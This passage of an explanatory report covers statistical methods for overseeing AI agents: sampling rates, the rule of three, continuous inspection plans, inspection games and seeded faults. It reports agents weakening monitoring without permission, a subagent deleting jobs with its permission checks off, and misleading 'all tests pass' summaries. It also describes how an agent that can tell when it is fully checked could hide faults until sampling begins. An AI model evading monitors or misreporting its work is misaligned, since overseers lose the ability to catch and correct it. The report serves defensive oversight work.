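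The maintenance agent's overseer could do the same by writing ask rules for customer emails and the other irreversible calls. A person would then review the 3 irreversible calls an hour, regardless of the classifier's decision. The classifier could handle most of the 30 reversible calls that affect things outside the workspace, and ordinary file edits would run without review by either.

The overseer would still need to check the classifier. Gusto found that about 10 percent of its sessions included a block, which Anthropic and Vorwerck present as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the earlier version's false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session of 26 harmless calls would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one block. The overseer therefore can't tell much from the number of blocks about how many dangerous actions the classifier stops. The overseer could identify false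 alarms by reading the blocked calls, but would have to check the allowed calls to find dangerous actions the classifier missed.

### METR's judgement of Anthropic's monitoring

Most published figures on these reviewers come from the companies that sell them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined Anthropic's wider monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) was low as of July.

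Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

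Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. The monitoring they assessed covers Anthropic's own use of its models and includes both after-the-fact checks and classifiers that block actions. Their judgement therefore doesn't show how often auto mode fails.

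It is still a reason to be cautious about relying on a company's published evidence that its own monitoring works. It also suggests that monitoring will matter more as models improve, because the limits of their abilities will offer less protection.

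## Reviewing a sample of actions

An automated reviewer usually allows far more calls than a person could check afterwards. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments of files. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help analyse them.

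*Sampling-based oversight* means reviewing a chosen fraction of actions, usually after they happen, instead of all of them. An overseer might do this to estimate how often a loop goes wrong, to find particular faults, or to discourage misconduct. Each purpose requires a different sample. To estimate how often a loop goes wrong, the overseer must choose actions at random with known probabilities, so most of the sample will be routine. To find faults, the overseer should choose actions that look suspicious. To discourage misconduct, the overseer must make sure that nobody can predict which actions will be reviewed, and that the penalty for getting caught outweighs the gain from misconduct.

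A sample chosen for one purpose can mislead when used for another. If an overseer reviews 20 flagged calls and finds 5 faults, that doesn't mean a quarter of all calls are faulty. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes customer-service agents at a food-delivery company, where targeted and random inspections have separate queues and totals. This prevents anyone from reporting the results of targeted inspections as an overall fault rate.

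### The chance of finding a fault

Let s be the share of a loop's actions that the overseer reviews, choosing each one independently at random, and d the chance that the overseer notices a fault in an action under review. A single faulty action then comes to light with probability s × d and escapes with probability 1 − s × d. If there are k faulty actions, they all escape with probability (1 − s × d)^k, so the chance of finding at least one is

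1 − (1 − s × d)^k.

The table gives this chance for three combinations of s and d. The 13.6 percent in the second row is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, and the other rates are illustrative.

| Share reviewed (s) | Faults noticed (d) | One faulty action | Ten | Fifty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 80% | 4% | 34% | 87% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 0.7% | 7% | 29% |
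| 20% | 80% | 16% | 83% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling catches repeated behavior more reliably than single events. A 5 percent sample will probably show within a few days that a coding subagent regularly skips a failing test, but it will almost certainly miss the subagent deleting one wrong file.

The detection rate d matters as much as the sampling rate and is harder to know without testing the reviewer. If a model reads the sample first and passes on only what it flags, d has to cover every step from the model's reading to a person recognising the fault. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts, but not how often those transcripts reach human review. The two rates can differ because later filters can discard a transcript that the monitor flagged.

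### What a clean sample proves

A review that finds no faults still leaves some uncertainty. If a share p of actions is faulty, the chance that n random actions are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest fault rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is approximately

p = 3 / n.

By the *rule of three*, if n random samples contain no faults, the fault rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure and may be tempted to think the risk is zero. For an agent, 300 clean samples put the fault rate below about 1 percent, if the reviewer misses nothing. If the reviewer notices only 80 percent of faults,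 the limit rises to 3 / (300 × 0.8), or 1.25 percent. If the reviewer notices only 13.6 percent, as the testers did, it rises to about 7 percent.

Stronger assurances take much more review time. Concluding that the rate is below 0.1 percent requires 3,000 clean samples, which take more than eight hours to review at 10 seconds each and 100 hours at 2 minutes each.

Anthropic reviewed a small random sample of transcripts after it discovered that contractors' conversations had run for nearly a year without its bioweapon filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a model searched the conversations and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to get harmful answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62, which was sensible because they were the most suspicious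 group. They also read 30 random transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse in either set. By the rule of three, the 30 clean transcripts are consistent with a misuse rate of up to about 10 percent in the exercises, or roughly three dozen of the 378.

A measured fault rate also applies only to the work it was measured on. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a model to look for severe misbehaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions. In a public dataset, agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9 percent of sessions. In 3,671 sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, the rate was 0.0 percent. If the count there was exactly zero, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.08 percent, less than a twentieth of the public rate. A team that used either rate to predict how often its own agents would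 do this could be badly wrong.

### Choosing which actions to review

*Simple random sampling* gives every action the same chance of review. The share of faulty actions in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share overall, and nobody has to judge in advance which actions are risky. But rare kinds of action are also rare in the sample. A 5 percent sample of the maintenance agent's 600 calls an hour contains about 30 calls, of which only one or two reach outside the workspace (illustrative numbers).

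*Stratified sampling* divides the actions into groups and samples each group at its own rate. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) used it to audit 150 runs by agents that operate a computer through its screen. The runs came from five benchmarks, with a quota for each benchmark and a rotation between agents, so that the most common kind of run wouldn't dominate the sample. Because the benchmarks had scored all 150 runs as failures, the audit can show how often they wrongly scored a run as a failure, but not how often they wrongly scored one as a success. Similarly, an overseer who reviews only blocked calls can't tell how often a call that should have been blocked was allowed.

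*Risk-weighted sampling* gives each action its own chance of review, which might rise with an automated reviewer's risk score. The overseer finds more faults for the same effort, but the share of faults in the sample overstates the share among all actions. To correct this, the overseer should count each reviewed action as 1 divided by its chance of review. A reviewed action that had a 1-in-100 chance counts as 100 actions, so the estimated total is correct on average.

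The maintenance agent makes 4,800 calls in an eight-hour day. In an illustrative case, an automated reviewer scores 200 of these as high risk, and the overseer reviews half of them and 1 percent of the other 4,600. The overseer finds 5 faults in the 100 high-risk calls reviewed and 1 in the 46 low-risk calls, so the raw fault rate is 6 in 146, or 4.1 percent. Weighting the faults to account for the different sampling rates counts each high-risk fault as 2 and each low-risk fault as 100, which gives an estimated 110 faults in 4,800 calls, or 2.3 percent.

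This estimate is unbiased but imprecise, because nearly all of it comes from one low-risk fault. Without that fault, the estimate would have been 0.2 percent. Reviewing 5 percent of the low-risk calls would take another 184 reviews, but each fault found there would count as 20 instead of 100. If low-risk calls had no chance of review, the estimate would leave them out, and no weighting could correct for that.

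Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, use a method that gets more out of each human review. A model first predicts the outcome of every action. People then review a random sample and use it to correct the predictions. Applied to faults, the estimate is the average, over all actions, of

m + (R / φ) × (Y − m),

where m is the predicted chance of a fault and φ is the action's chance of human review. R is 1 if a person reviewed the action and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 if the action was faulty. An unreviewed action contributes only its prediction. A reviewed one also contributes the prediction's error, scaled up to stand for similar actions that nobody read. The estimate stays unbiased even when the predictions are poor, provided the people are right and the overseer knows φ.

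The random reviews are necessary because a model's error rate changes with the material it reviews. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which one AI judge recognised 84 percent of agents' successes in the shortest third of runs but 18 percent in the longest third. In their own simulation of four agents, correcting the judge's scores with a single error rate left errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Adding random human reviews kept the average error for every agent below 0.3 points.

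They also work out how to allocate a limited number of reviews to get the most precise estimate. Every action should have some minimum chance of review. Above that minimum, the chance of review, φ, should be proportional to √(m × (1 − m)), where m is the chance of a fault. This is largest where the outcome is most uncertain. A call with a 5 percent chance of a fault should get about 7 times as many reviews as a call with a 0.1 percent chance, though it is 50 times as likely to be faulty. An overseer searching for faults would favour the riskier call much more strongly. In one of their simulations, the ideal allocation reduced variance by only about 8 percent compared with a uniform sample, so a team that just wants a fault rate can often use a uniform sample.

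Looking at the results too often causes a more serious error. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of work and recalculated an ordinary 95 percent interval after every task, up to 3,000 tasks. The interval contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5 percent of the streams. An overseer who watches a dashboard and stops reviewing as soon as the numbers look good makes this error. To avoid it, the overseer can fix the number of reviews in advance or use the wider intervals that Ameur and colleagues designed for repeated looks, which contained the true rate at every look in 99.5 percent of the streams.

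### Calls from the same subagent

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes that the rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability. Calls from one subagent are rarely independent. A subagent that has misread its task may get the next 30 calls wrong for the same reason, while one that has understood it may get all 30 right, so reading more calls from the same run adds little information.

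Survey statisticians estimate this loss with the formula

effective sample size = n / (1 + (c − 1) × ρ),

where c is the number of sampled calls from each run and ρ measures how alike calls in the same run are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Take 300 clean calls, 30 from each of ten runs, with ρ = 0.3 (illustrative numbers). The effective sample size is 300 / 9.7, or about 31, and the upper limit on the fault rate is closer to 10 percent than to 1. One call from each of 300 runs would support the 1 percent figure.

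Ignoring such groups can also make equally good agents appear to differ. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 code repositories. In 18.8 percent of simulations, treating the tasks as independent led to a false claim that some system was better than another. Treating each repository as a group reduced this to 3.5 percent.

An overseer who reads only isolated calls will also miss faults that depend on context. It makes sense to draw runs at random, read a connected stretch of each, and use the number of runs as the sample size.

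To find faults that arise between loops, an overseer needs a sample that includes related actions from different loops. For example, the maintenance agent's updater and test watcher undo each other's work every day. If the overseer reviews a random 5 percent of calls, each chosen independently, the chance of seeing both halves of a given conflict is 5 percent of 5 percent, or 0.25 percent, and the chance of seeing at least one matching pair in 30 days is only 7 percent. If the overseer instead picks 5 percent of all combinations of a day and a shared file, and reads everything that any loop did to that file that day, the 30-day chance is 79 percent. The overseer can also sample by shared credential or outside recipient in the same way.

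### A minimum share for every loop

Sampling in proportion to volume selects few actions from quiet loops. If the updater makes 10 calls a night (an illustrative figure), a 5 percent sample contains none of them on 60 percent of nights. Nobody watches the updater run, so the sample may be the only oversight it gets. The overseer could review at least one complete updater run a week, however few calls it makes, and weight the result when combining it with those from busier loops.

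*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's report, lists how much of each kind of internal traffic Anthropic reviewed when monitoring its own staff's agents. One monitor reviewed every response with extended reasoning from common agent programs. Another reviewed 25 percent of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2 percent of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and about 0.02 percent of everything else. A further stage filtered out false alarms and sent about 50 runs a week to researchers.

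According to the commentary, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk happened in traffic sampled at a rate of 0.2 percent. At that rate, about 350 faulty actions would have to occur before even a monitor that never missed a fault had a 50 percent chance of catching one. Varying the rate by expected risk is reasonable, but it depends on knowing where the risk is, and here the serious cases occurred in a category that got little attention.

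Some agents had no monitoring. Anthropic wasn't logging one employee's AI use when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. Old instructions made the agent start subagents with their permission checks off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The deletion alerted Anthropic to the problem. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

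Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. GovAI recommends that companies report the fraction of outputs they monitor for each type of deployment. The maintenance agent's overseer could keep a similar list, showing the fraction monitored for each loop, and start by checking whether any loop is missing.

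### Dodge's plan for a new subagent

A fixed sampling rate is too low for a loop that nobody knows yet and wasteful for one that has worked well for months. Harold Dodge, who worked on quality control at the Bell Telephone system, published a solution in 1943 for goods that come off a production line one after another. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes the plan and its many successors. It works as follows:

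1. Check every item until i items in a row are free of faults.
2. Then check only a random fraction f of the items.
3. As soon as a checked item turns out to be faulty, go back to checking everything.

If the fault rate p is constant, the share of items that the inspector checks in the long run is

F = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i).

The inspector replaces every faulty item found, so the share of faulty items that remains is p × (1 − F).

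When the maintenance agent gets a new coding subagent, the overseer could check all of the subagent's workspace calls until 50 in a row are clean, then check one in ten. The subagent doesn't have to wait for these checks, since the overseer can undo a bad edit afterwards. The table shows the results for several fault rates, assuming the overseer notices and corrects every fault in the reviewed calls (all figures are illustrative).

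| Faulty calls | Average calls checked before sampling starts | Share of calls checked in the long run | Faulty calls that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 65 | 16% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 87 | 23% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 240 | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1,930 | 96% | 0.4% |

The plan automatically shifts review to the loops that need it. The overseer soon checks fewer of a good subagent's calls but keeps checking nearly all of a bad one's, which is a sign that somebody should fix or remove it. The share of faulty calls left after review never exceeds about 2.2 percent, because a higher fault rate leads to more checking.

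That ceiling no longer holds if the reviewer misses faults. If a subagent gets 5 percent of its calls wrong and the reviewer catches 80 percent of the faults in the calls it checks (d = 80 percent), 3.2 percent of all calls remain wrong, compared with 2.0 percent when the reviewer catches every fault. If the subagent gets 20 percent of its calls wrong, 4 percent remain wrong even though the reviewer checks almost every call.

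Dodge also assumed that the process was in "statistical control", which Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define as a constant fault probability with independent items. An agent meets neither condition. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but a different one. According to Hryniewicz, the limit is

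(1/f − 1) / (i + 1/f),

which comes to 9 / 60, or 15 percent, for the new subagent. To reach it, every call would have to be clean during full checking and faulty as soon as sampling began. Statisticians have attributed this pattern to an all-knowing "evil demon" and criticised the limit as unrealistic.

A milder version could easily happen to a new subagent without any demon. People tend to start it on simple tasks while they watch it closely, then give it harder ones once it has earned some trust. The 50 clean calls would then be evidence only about the simple tasks. It would help to include difficult tasks in the first stage, or to return to full checking when the type of work changes.

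Sampling is also slow to catch a subagent that suddenly gets worse. If the overseer checks one call in ten, the subagent will make 10 faulty calls on average by the time one enters the sample. This average is the same however common the faults are, but rarer faults take longer to accumulate.

Later plans make the return to full checking less abrupt. In one by Dodge and Torrey, the inspector returns to full checking only if a second fault turns up soon after the first. Another version also checks the next four items after the first fault, to catch a process that has suddenly got worse. Lieberman and Solomon added several sampling levels, so that a long clean record might lower the rate from one in ten to one in a hundred. In a plan by Derman and colleagues, the inspector who finds a fault checks the whole block of items it came from. This last plan suits agents well because a faulty call is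 often part of a faulty run.

*Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* (Girshick, 1948) describes another option, which doesn't need a stable process. The US Census Bureau used it to control clerical errors in coding and punching cards. To apply it to a subagent, the overseer could divide the calls into blocks of 20 and check one random call from each block. When the third fault turns up, the overseer counts the blocks so far. If there are at least 100, the count starts again. If there are only 40, the overseer checks every call in the next 60 blocks. In the long run, no more than 2.85 percent of calls remain faulty, whatever the pattern of faults.

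The guarantee takes a lot of work, since 60 blocks are 1,200 calls. As Girshick stresses, it also covers only the average, so faults can still cluster. Two hundred wrong edits could ruin a release if they all came in one afternoon, though they may be only a nuisance if spread over a month.

### What an update does to the record

Changing the model or prompt behind a subagent creates, for statistical purposes, a new subagent. Ameur and colleagues limit their guarantee for repeated looks to a single agent that isn't updated along the way. The old record can't count towards the 300 clean samples, but it is still useful background because the new version will probably resemble the old one.

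In the customer-service system that Jiang and colleagues describe, the share of bad cases fell from 6.42 to 1.97 percent over five rounds of retraining. An average over all the versions would have overstated the faults of the latest one. If an update makes an agent worse, an average hides the problem.

Policy changes also complicate the record because they change what counts as a fault. If the company shortens its refund period on Monday, a refund that was correct on Friday may be wrong under the new policy. Jiang and colleagues judge each failure against the policy in force when it happened. The maintenance agent's log should therefore record the versions of the model, the prompt and the rules for every call in the sample.

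Frequent model updates limit how much an overseer can learn about any one version. An overseer who reviews 20 calls a day and gets a new model every ten working days can review at most 200 calls from each version. Even if all 200 calls are independent and free of faults, the version's fault rate could be as high as 1.5 percent.

Under Dodge's plan, an update should send the loop back to full checking. If all four coding subagents get the new model at once, the overseer has to check at least 200 calls before sampling can resume. At 2 minutes each, that takes nearly seven hours (illustrative numbers). Updating one subagent first would spread the work and limit the damage from a bad version. For a small change in wording, temporarily raising the sampling rate might be enough, although even small changes to a prompt can have large effects.

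### When the inspected party responds

Unlike machine parts, people change their behavior when they might be inspected, and some AI agents may too. Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who might gain from breaking a rule.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, begins with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger who expects to pay as much in fines as in fares has no reason to avoid buying a ticket. This happens when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine, so a €3 fare and a €60 fine would require checking 5 percent of passengers (illustrative prices). More generally, if someone gains g from undetected misconduct and loses b when caught, misconduct doesn't pay if the chance of detection is greater than

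g / (g + b).

With the 5 percent sample and 80 percent detection rate from earlier, the chance of detecting one act is 4 percent, so the penalty has to be more than 24 times the gain to deter it. Repeated misconduct is easier to deter because the chance of getting caught grows with each act.

The real figures in Munich roughly matched the formula, but the fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. One reason, according to Avenhaus, was that regular fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors before a check began. A sample of agent actions can be just as predictable. Reviewing every twentieth call is a standard method in factories, but if the updater makes exactly 20 calls each night, the reviewer will see the same step every time. A random sample avoids this, and if the overseer draws it after the calls have run, nothing can reveal during the run which calls will be reviewed,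 as long as the agent can't alter the log.

An overseer should announce its review policy but keep secret which actions it will review. In one of Avenhaus's models, where inspections can produce false alarms, the inspected party sometimes breaks the rules unless the inspector commits to an inspection strategy and announces it credibly. After such an announcement, obeying the rules is the inspected party's best response. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls this inspector leadership. An overseer of AI agents could announce that it reviews 5 percent of calls and that every loop is included, without revealing which calls it will review.

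According to the theory, reviewers should also inspect most often where an agent gains most from breaking the rules, and violations will be concentrated there too. For an agent under pressure to finish a task, those actions might be changes to tests, edits to its own permission settings and reports that work is complete. The fault rate among them would be a poor estimate of the fault rate among ordinary file edits.

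Deterrence applies most clearly to the people around the agents. An engineer who knows about the reviews is less likely to turn off a subagent's permission checks, because they might have to explain the change. It is much less certain that sampling deters an agent. Subagents often have no memory of earlier reviews, and a fine would not affect them. Reviews could still affect later behaviour if developers use the results in training, but that training might also teach a model to avoid detection.

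A subagent that can tell when it is under full checking could work cleanly in the first stage of Dodge's plan and introduce faults in the second, which would come close to the plan's worst case. The overseer should therefore not reveal the current stage in anything the subagent can read. Research on controlling agents that may work against their overseers also combines automated scoring with a limited number of human audits.

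### Faults found too late

Reviewing an irreversible call afterwards cannot prevent it, so sampling the maintenance agent's 3 irreversible calls an hour is useful mainly for finding out whether the check made before each call works.

For reversible actions, the delay before review can matter more than the sample size. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic's search for models that had reached the open internet flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. Anthropic did not find one incident from January until August. After a delay that long, it may be too late to undo an action that someone could have reversed in an hour.

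The overseer should therefore schedule reviews according to how long each kind of action stays reversible. Railway now holds deletions for 48 hours, so a daily review of pending deletions could stop a bad one. With a weekly review, deletions from five of the seven days would already be final.

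## How to tell whether oversight is working

An agent that has never caused a disaster may have a good overseer, or it may not have tried anything disastrous yet. To tell these apart, it helps to split up the argument that a person in the loop makes an agent safe. The argument has five premises:

1. The person sees the harmful action.
2. The person sees it in time to prevent or undo the harm.
3. The person understands what the action will do.
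4. The person is willing to refuse it.
5. The refusal takes effect.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that companies building agents concentrate on ways to intervene, such as pause buttons, and neglect the knowledge and visibility people need to decide when and how to use them.

### Testing the premises

Checking whether the overseer sees the relevant actions requires comparing the review records with a record from outside the agent. For the maintenance agent, this could mean comparing the approved customer emails with the mail server's list of sent emails. An email that appears only on the server's list bypassed the approval gate. The gate's log isn't enough to detect this, because it contains only the actions that reached the gate.

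To tell whether an overseer sees actions in time, evaluators need to know when the overseer reviewed each action and when it became too late to undo. They can then calculate the share of actions reviewed before the deadline, which is more useful than the average delay because an average can hide late reviews. For example, if each action can be undone for an hour, and the overseer reviews nine actions after one minute and the tenth after three hours, the average delay is only about 19 minutes even though one review in ten came too late.

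Whether reviewers understand what they approve is harder to measure. One method is to pick a few requests at random, ask the reviewer to predict what each action will change, and compare the prediction with the result. For high-stakes moments, Mitchell and colleagues suggest similar questions, such as what assumption an approval rests on. Reviewers asked at every request would soon answer automatically.

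A reviewer may understand that an action is harmful and approve it anyway, because a release is due or a refusal would annoy a colleague. Comparing how often reviewers refuse similar requests shortly before a deadline and at quieter times would give some indication of whether this is happening. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer not be someone who benefits when the agent's work is approved, but in many teams the person who approves a coding agent's actions also needs the code.

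Finally, a drill can test whether refusals take effect. The overseer refuses a harmless action, then checks the outside system to confirm that the agent didn't take it by another route. In a second drill, the overseer should stop all seven loops and check what keeps running. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, so this drill should also include restoring the system to such a state.

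The premises have to hold together. Suppose a harmful action has a 95 percent chance of reaching the maintenance agent's overseer. If it does, suppose there is a 90 percent chance that it arrives in time, then a 60 percent chance that the overseer understands it, a 90 percent chance that they refuse it, and a 95 percent chance that the refusal works (all illustrative). The chance of stopping the action is

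0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95,

or about 44 percent. A perfect stop button would raise this only to 46 percent, while raising understanding to 80 percent would raise it to 58. A team that measures only the easiest premise to test may therefore spend its effort in the wrong place.

### Seeded faults

A *seeded fault* is a harmless error deliberately placed in a review stream to test whether the reviewer notices it. Airport baggage screening has an established version of this test, called threat image projection. Software inserts fake images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of real passengers' bags and records whether the screener catches them. After the screener decides, a message reveals that the threat was fake.

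Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for agents, under the name "canaries". For the maintenance agent, a seeded fault might be a request to email a customer list that includes people who have unsubscribed. The email is not sent even if the overseer approves the request.

If the reviewer catches h of n seeded faults, the estimated detection rate is h / n. To find the uncertainty, a common approximation adds two catches and two misses, which gives

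p = (h + 2) / (n + 4),

and the 95 percent interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / (n + 4)).

The table applies this to a reviewer who catches 80 percent of the seeded faults (illustrative numbers).

| Seeded faults | Caught | 95 percent interval for the detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

The maintenance agent's overseer reviews 24 irreversible calls in an eight-hour day. At one seeded fault a day, collecting enough results for the first row of the table would take a month of working days, and the last row would take more than a year and a half. If the overseer caught 16 of 20 faults one month and 12 of 20 the next, the drop could easily be chance. Several reviewers can pool their results, but the pooled figure can't be used to rate any one of them. Anthropic's 13.6 percent, for example, is precise to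 about two points either way, but only for its paid testers as a group.

A reviewer's score on seeded faults depends on which faults are used. A reviewer who catches all ten obvious faults and three of ten subtle ones scores 65 percent, but would probably score lower if more of the faults were subtle. It is better to report the catch rates for obvious and subtle faults separately, along with the share of ordinary requests the reviewer refuses.

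What a seeded fault tests depends on where it enters the system. A fault placed in the approval queue tests both whether the reviewer understands the problem and whether they are willing to refuse the action. Testing whether harmful actions reach the queue requires a loop to attempt a harmless action that should trigger an approval request. When a reviewer approves a seeded fault, asking whether they noticed anything wrong can help show whether they didn't understand the problem or were unwilling to refuse, though people may not admit they were unwilling.

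Seeding also changes the detection rate it measures, because people miss more faults when faults are rare. One seeded fault a day makes about one request in 25 bad, whereas the real rate might be one in a thousand. The measured detection rate therefore probably applies only while seeding continues, which is a reason to seed permanently rather than run a single test.

A bigger problem is that reviewers may learn to recognise the seeded faults. Someone might notice that they always arrive at 11 a.m., or that they mention customers who don't exist. If a reviewer recognises a share r of the faults as tests and catches the others at the true rate d, the measured rate is

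r + (1 − r) × d.

If a reviewer recognises half of the planted faults as tests and catches all of those, but catches only 40 percent of the rest, the reviewer scores 70 percent but would catch only 40 percent of real faults. Basing new test faults on real past mistakes makes them harder to recognise. If the detection rate falls sharply whenever a new kind of test fault appears, reviewers had probably learned to recognise the old kind.

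Reviewing one extra request a day takes about two minutes, but writing realistic faults takes much longer. The faults also have to stay out of the shared workspace, because the test watcher might fix a bug planted in the maintenance agent's code before the reviewer saw it, or a coding subagent might build on it. Putting the bug in a copy of the code that only the reviewer sees avoids this.

Seeded faults can also damage trust, because they are secret tests of employees. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers can reuse the data to evaluate performance, and that a measure loses its value once people work towards it. They suggest responding to a missed fault with a break, a change of task or retraining. Reviewers should know that the tests exist, but not which requests are tests.

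### Approval times and refusals

Approval times can show that someone did not read a request, but not that they did. At 250 words a minute, a 400-word request takes more than a minute and a half to read, so a person who approves it after three seconds hasn't read it. Someone who takes ten minutes may have read it closely or been away from their desk, and someone who knows that a manager checks the times can wait before clicking.

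Seeded faults can help explain a falling refusal rate. If refusals fall while the reviewer keeps catching the same share of seeded faults, the agent has probably improved. If that share also falls, the reviewer is probably paying less attention.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, since reviewers who no longer ask questions are probably not checking the agent's work. They also propose comparing the agent's writing style with signs of fatigue in reviewers. An agent trained on people's approvals may learn to write confident, simplified reports if tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim. Both measures are new proposals, so it isn't yet clear how well they work.

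### Checking the agent's account against the log

Much of what an overseer knows about an agent's work comes from the agent's own summary, because reading everything else takes too long even for small tasks. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birth cities of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take almost half an hour to read.

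An audit can measure how reliable the summaries are. The auditor takes a random sample of runs, lists the consequential actions in each raw log, and counts how many the summary leaves out. The auditor then counts how many of the summary's claims the log doesn't support. Both counts are necessary. If a subagent deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests pass, the claim is true but omits the most important fact. The agent's own explanation can't replace the log, as with the "confession" at PocketOS.

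Even an accurate summary can describe work done the wrong way. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies walked with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent all of them.

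That fly happened to walk at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance and the agent would have passed. The researchers found the problem only when they reviewed how the agent reached its answer. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With another recording, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

The laboratory had also seen errors that are hard to find even in the log. In another task, agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

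The lead researcher first checks a plot of the fly's left and right front legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so if the lines don't, something has gone wrong. The plot takes seconds to read and catches larger mistakes, though it wouldn't reveal a shift of one frame. An overseer of software agents could use similar checks, such as comparing the number of emails in a job with the number of customers it concerns.

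An overseer can also specify the method in advance, which leaves the agent fewer choices to get wrong. The laboratory's researchers debated how much detail to give. A detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that success was weak evidence of the agent's own ability. A sparse prompt exposed the agent's assumptions but left more room for bad ones. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, while the detailed one cost more to run. For everyday work, it is fine to give the agent the solution, but a good record under detailed instructions is weak evidence of how the agent will do with vague ones.

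These individual cases from one laboratory show that a test of the final answer can miss such shortcuts, but not how often agents take them.

### The shortcuts developers take

In a study published in June 2026, Dhanorkar and colleagues looked at how people oversee agents in ordinary software work. They interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All the developers used agents for work at least once a week, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. The researchers worked at Microsoft. Twelve of the developers did too, because developers elsewhere were often reluctant to discuss confidential work.

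The participants rarely watched agents in real time, perhaps because they gave them small tasks that finished quickly. They relied mostly on reviewing the results, and used four shortcuts to do so:

- **They treated the plan as a record of the work.** One developer checked the plan and the outcome and said of the steps between, "I don't care what it does in between."
- **They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.** One argued that if people could guarantee the tests, they would never need to look at the code.
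- **They skimmed.** Some looked over summaries, lists of changed functions or diagrams that the agent had drawn, and read further only if something looked odd.
- **They trusted the agent most where they knew least.** One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Another was reassured when two different agents gave similar answers.

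Each shortcut replaces part of the argument for human oversight with an assumption about the agent, and most of these assumptions are testable. For example, comparing plans with logs would show how often the agent departs from its plan, and seeding bugs that pass the tests would show how much the tests miss. Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar field is the most worrying shortcut, because the person can't judge whether the assumption is reasonable, and reading every line helps little if they wouldn't recognise a mistake.

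Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because agents produce more than anyone can examine, and invite debate about which shortcuts are acceptable. Their participants adjusted their oversight to the stakes. One read and approved every line that would go into a larger shared system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

The study can't show which shortcuts are safe because it didn't measure how many mistakes got through. It also covers mostly expert users at well-funded companies, who were working with agents from mid-2025. Less experienced people may take the same shortcuts but be less able to tell when those shortcuts fail.

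### More friction or fewer interruptions

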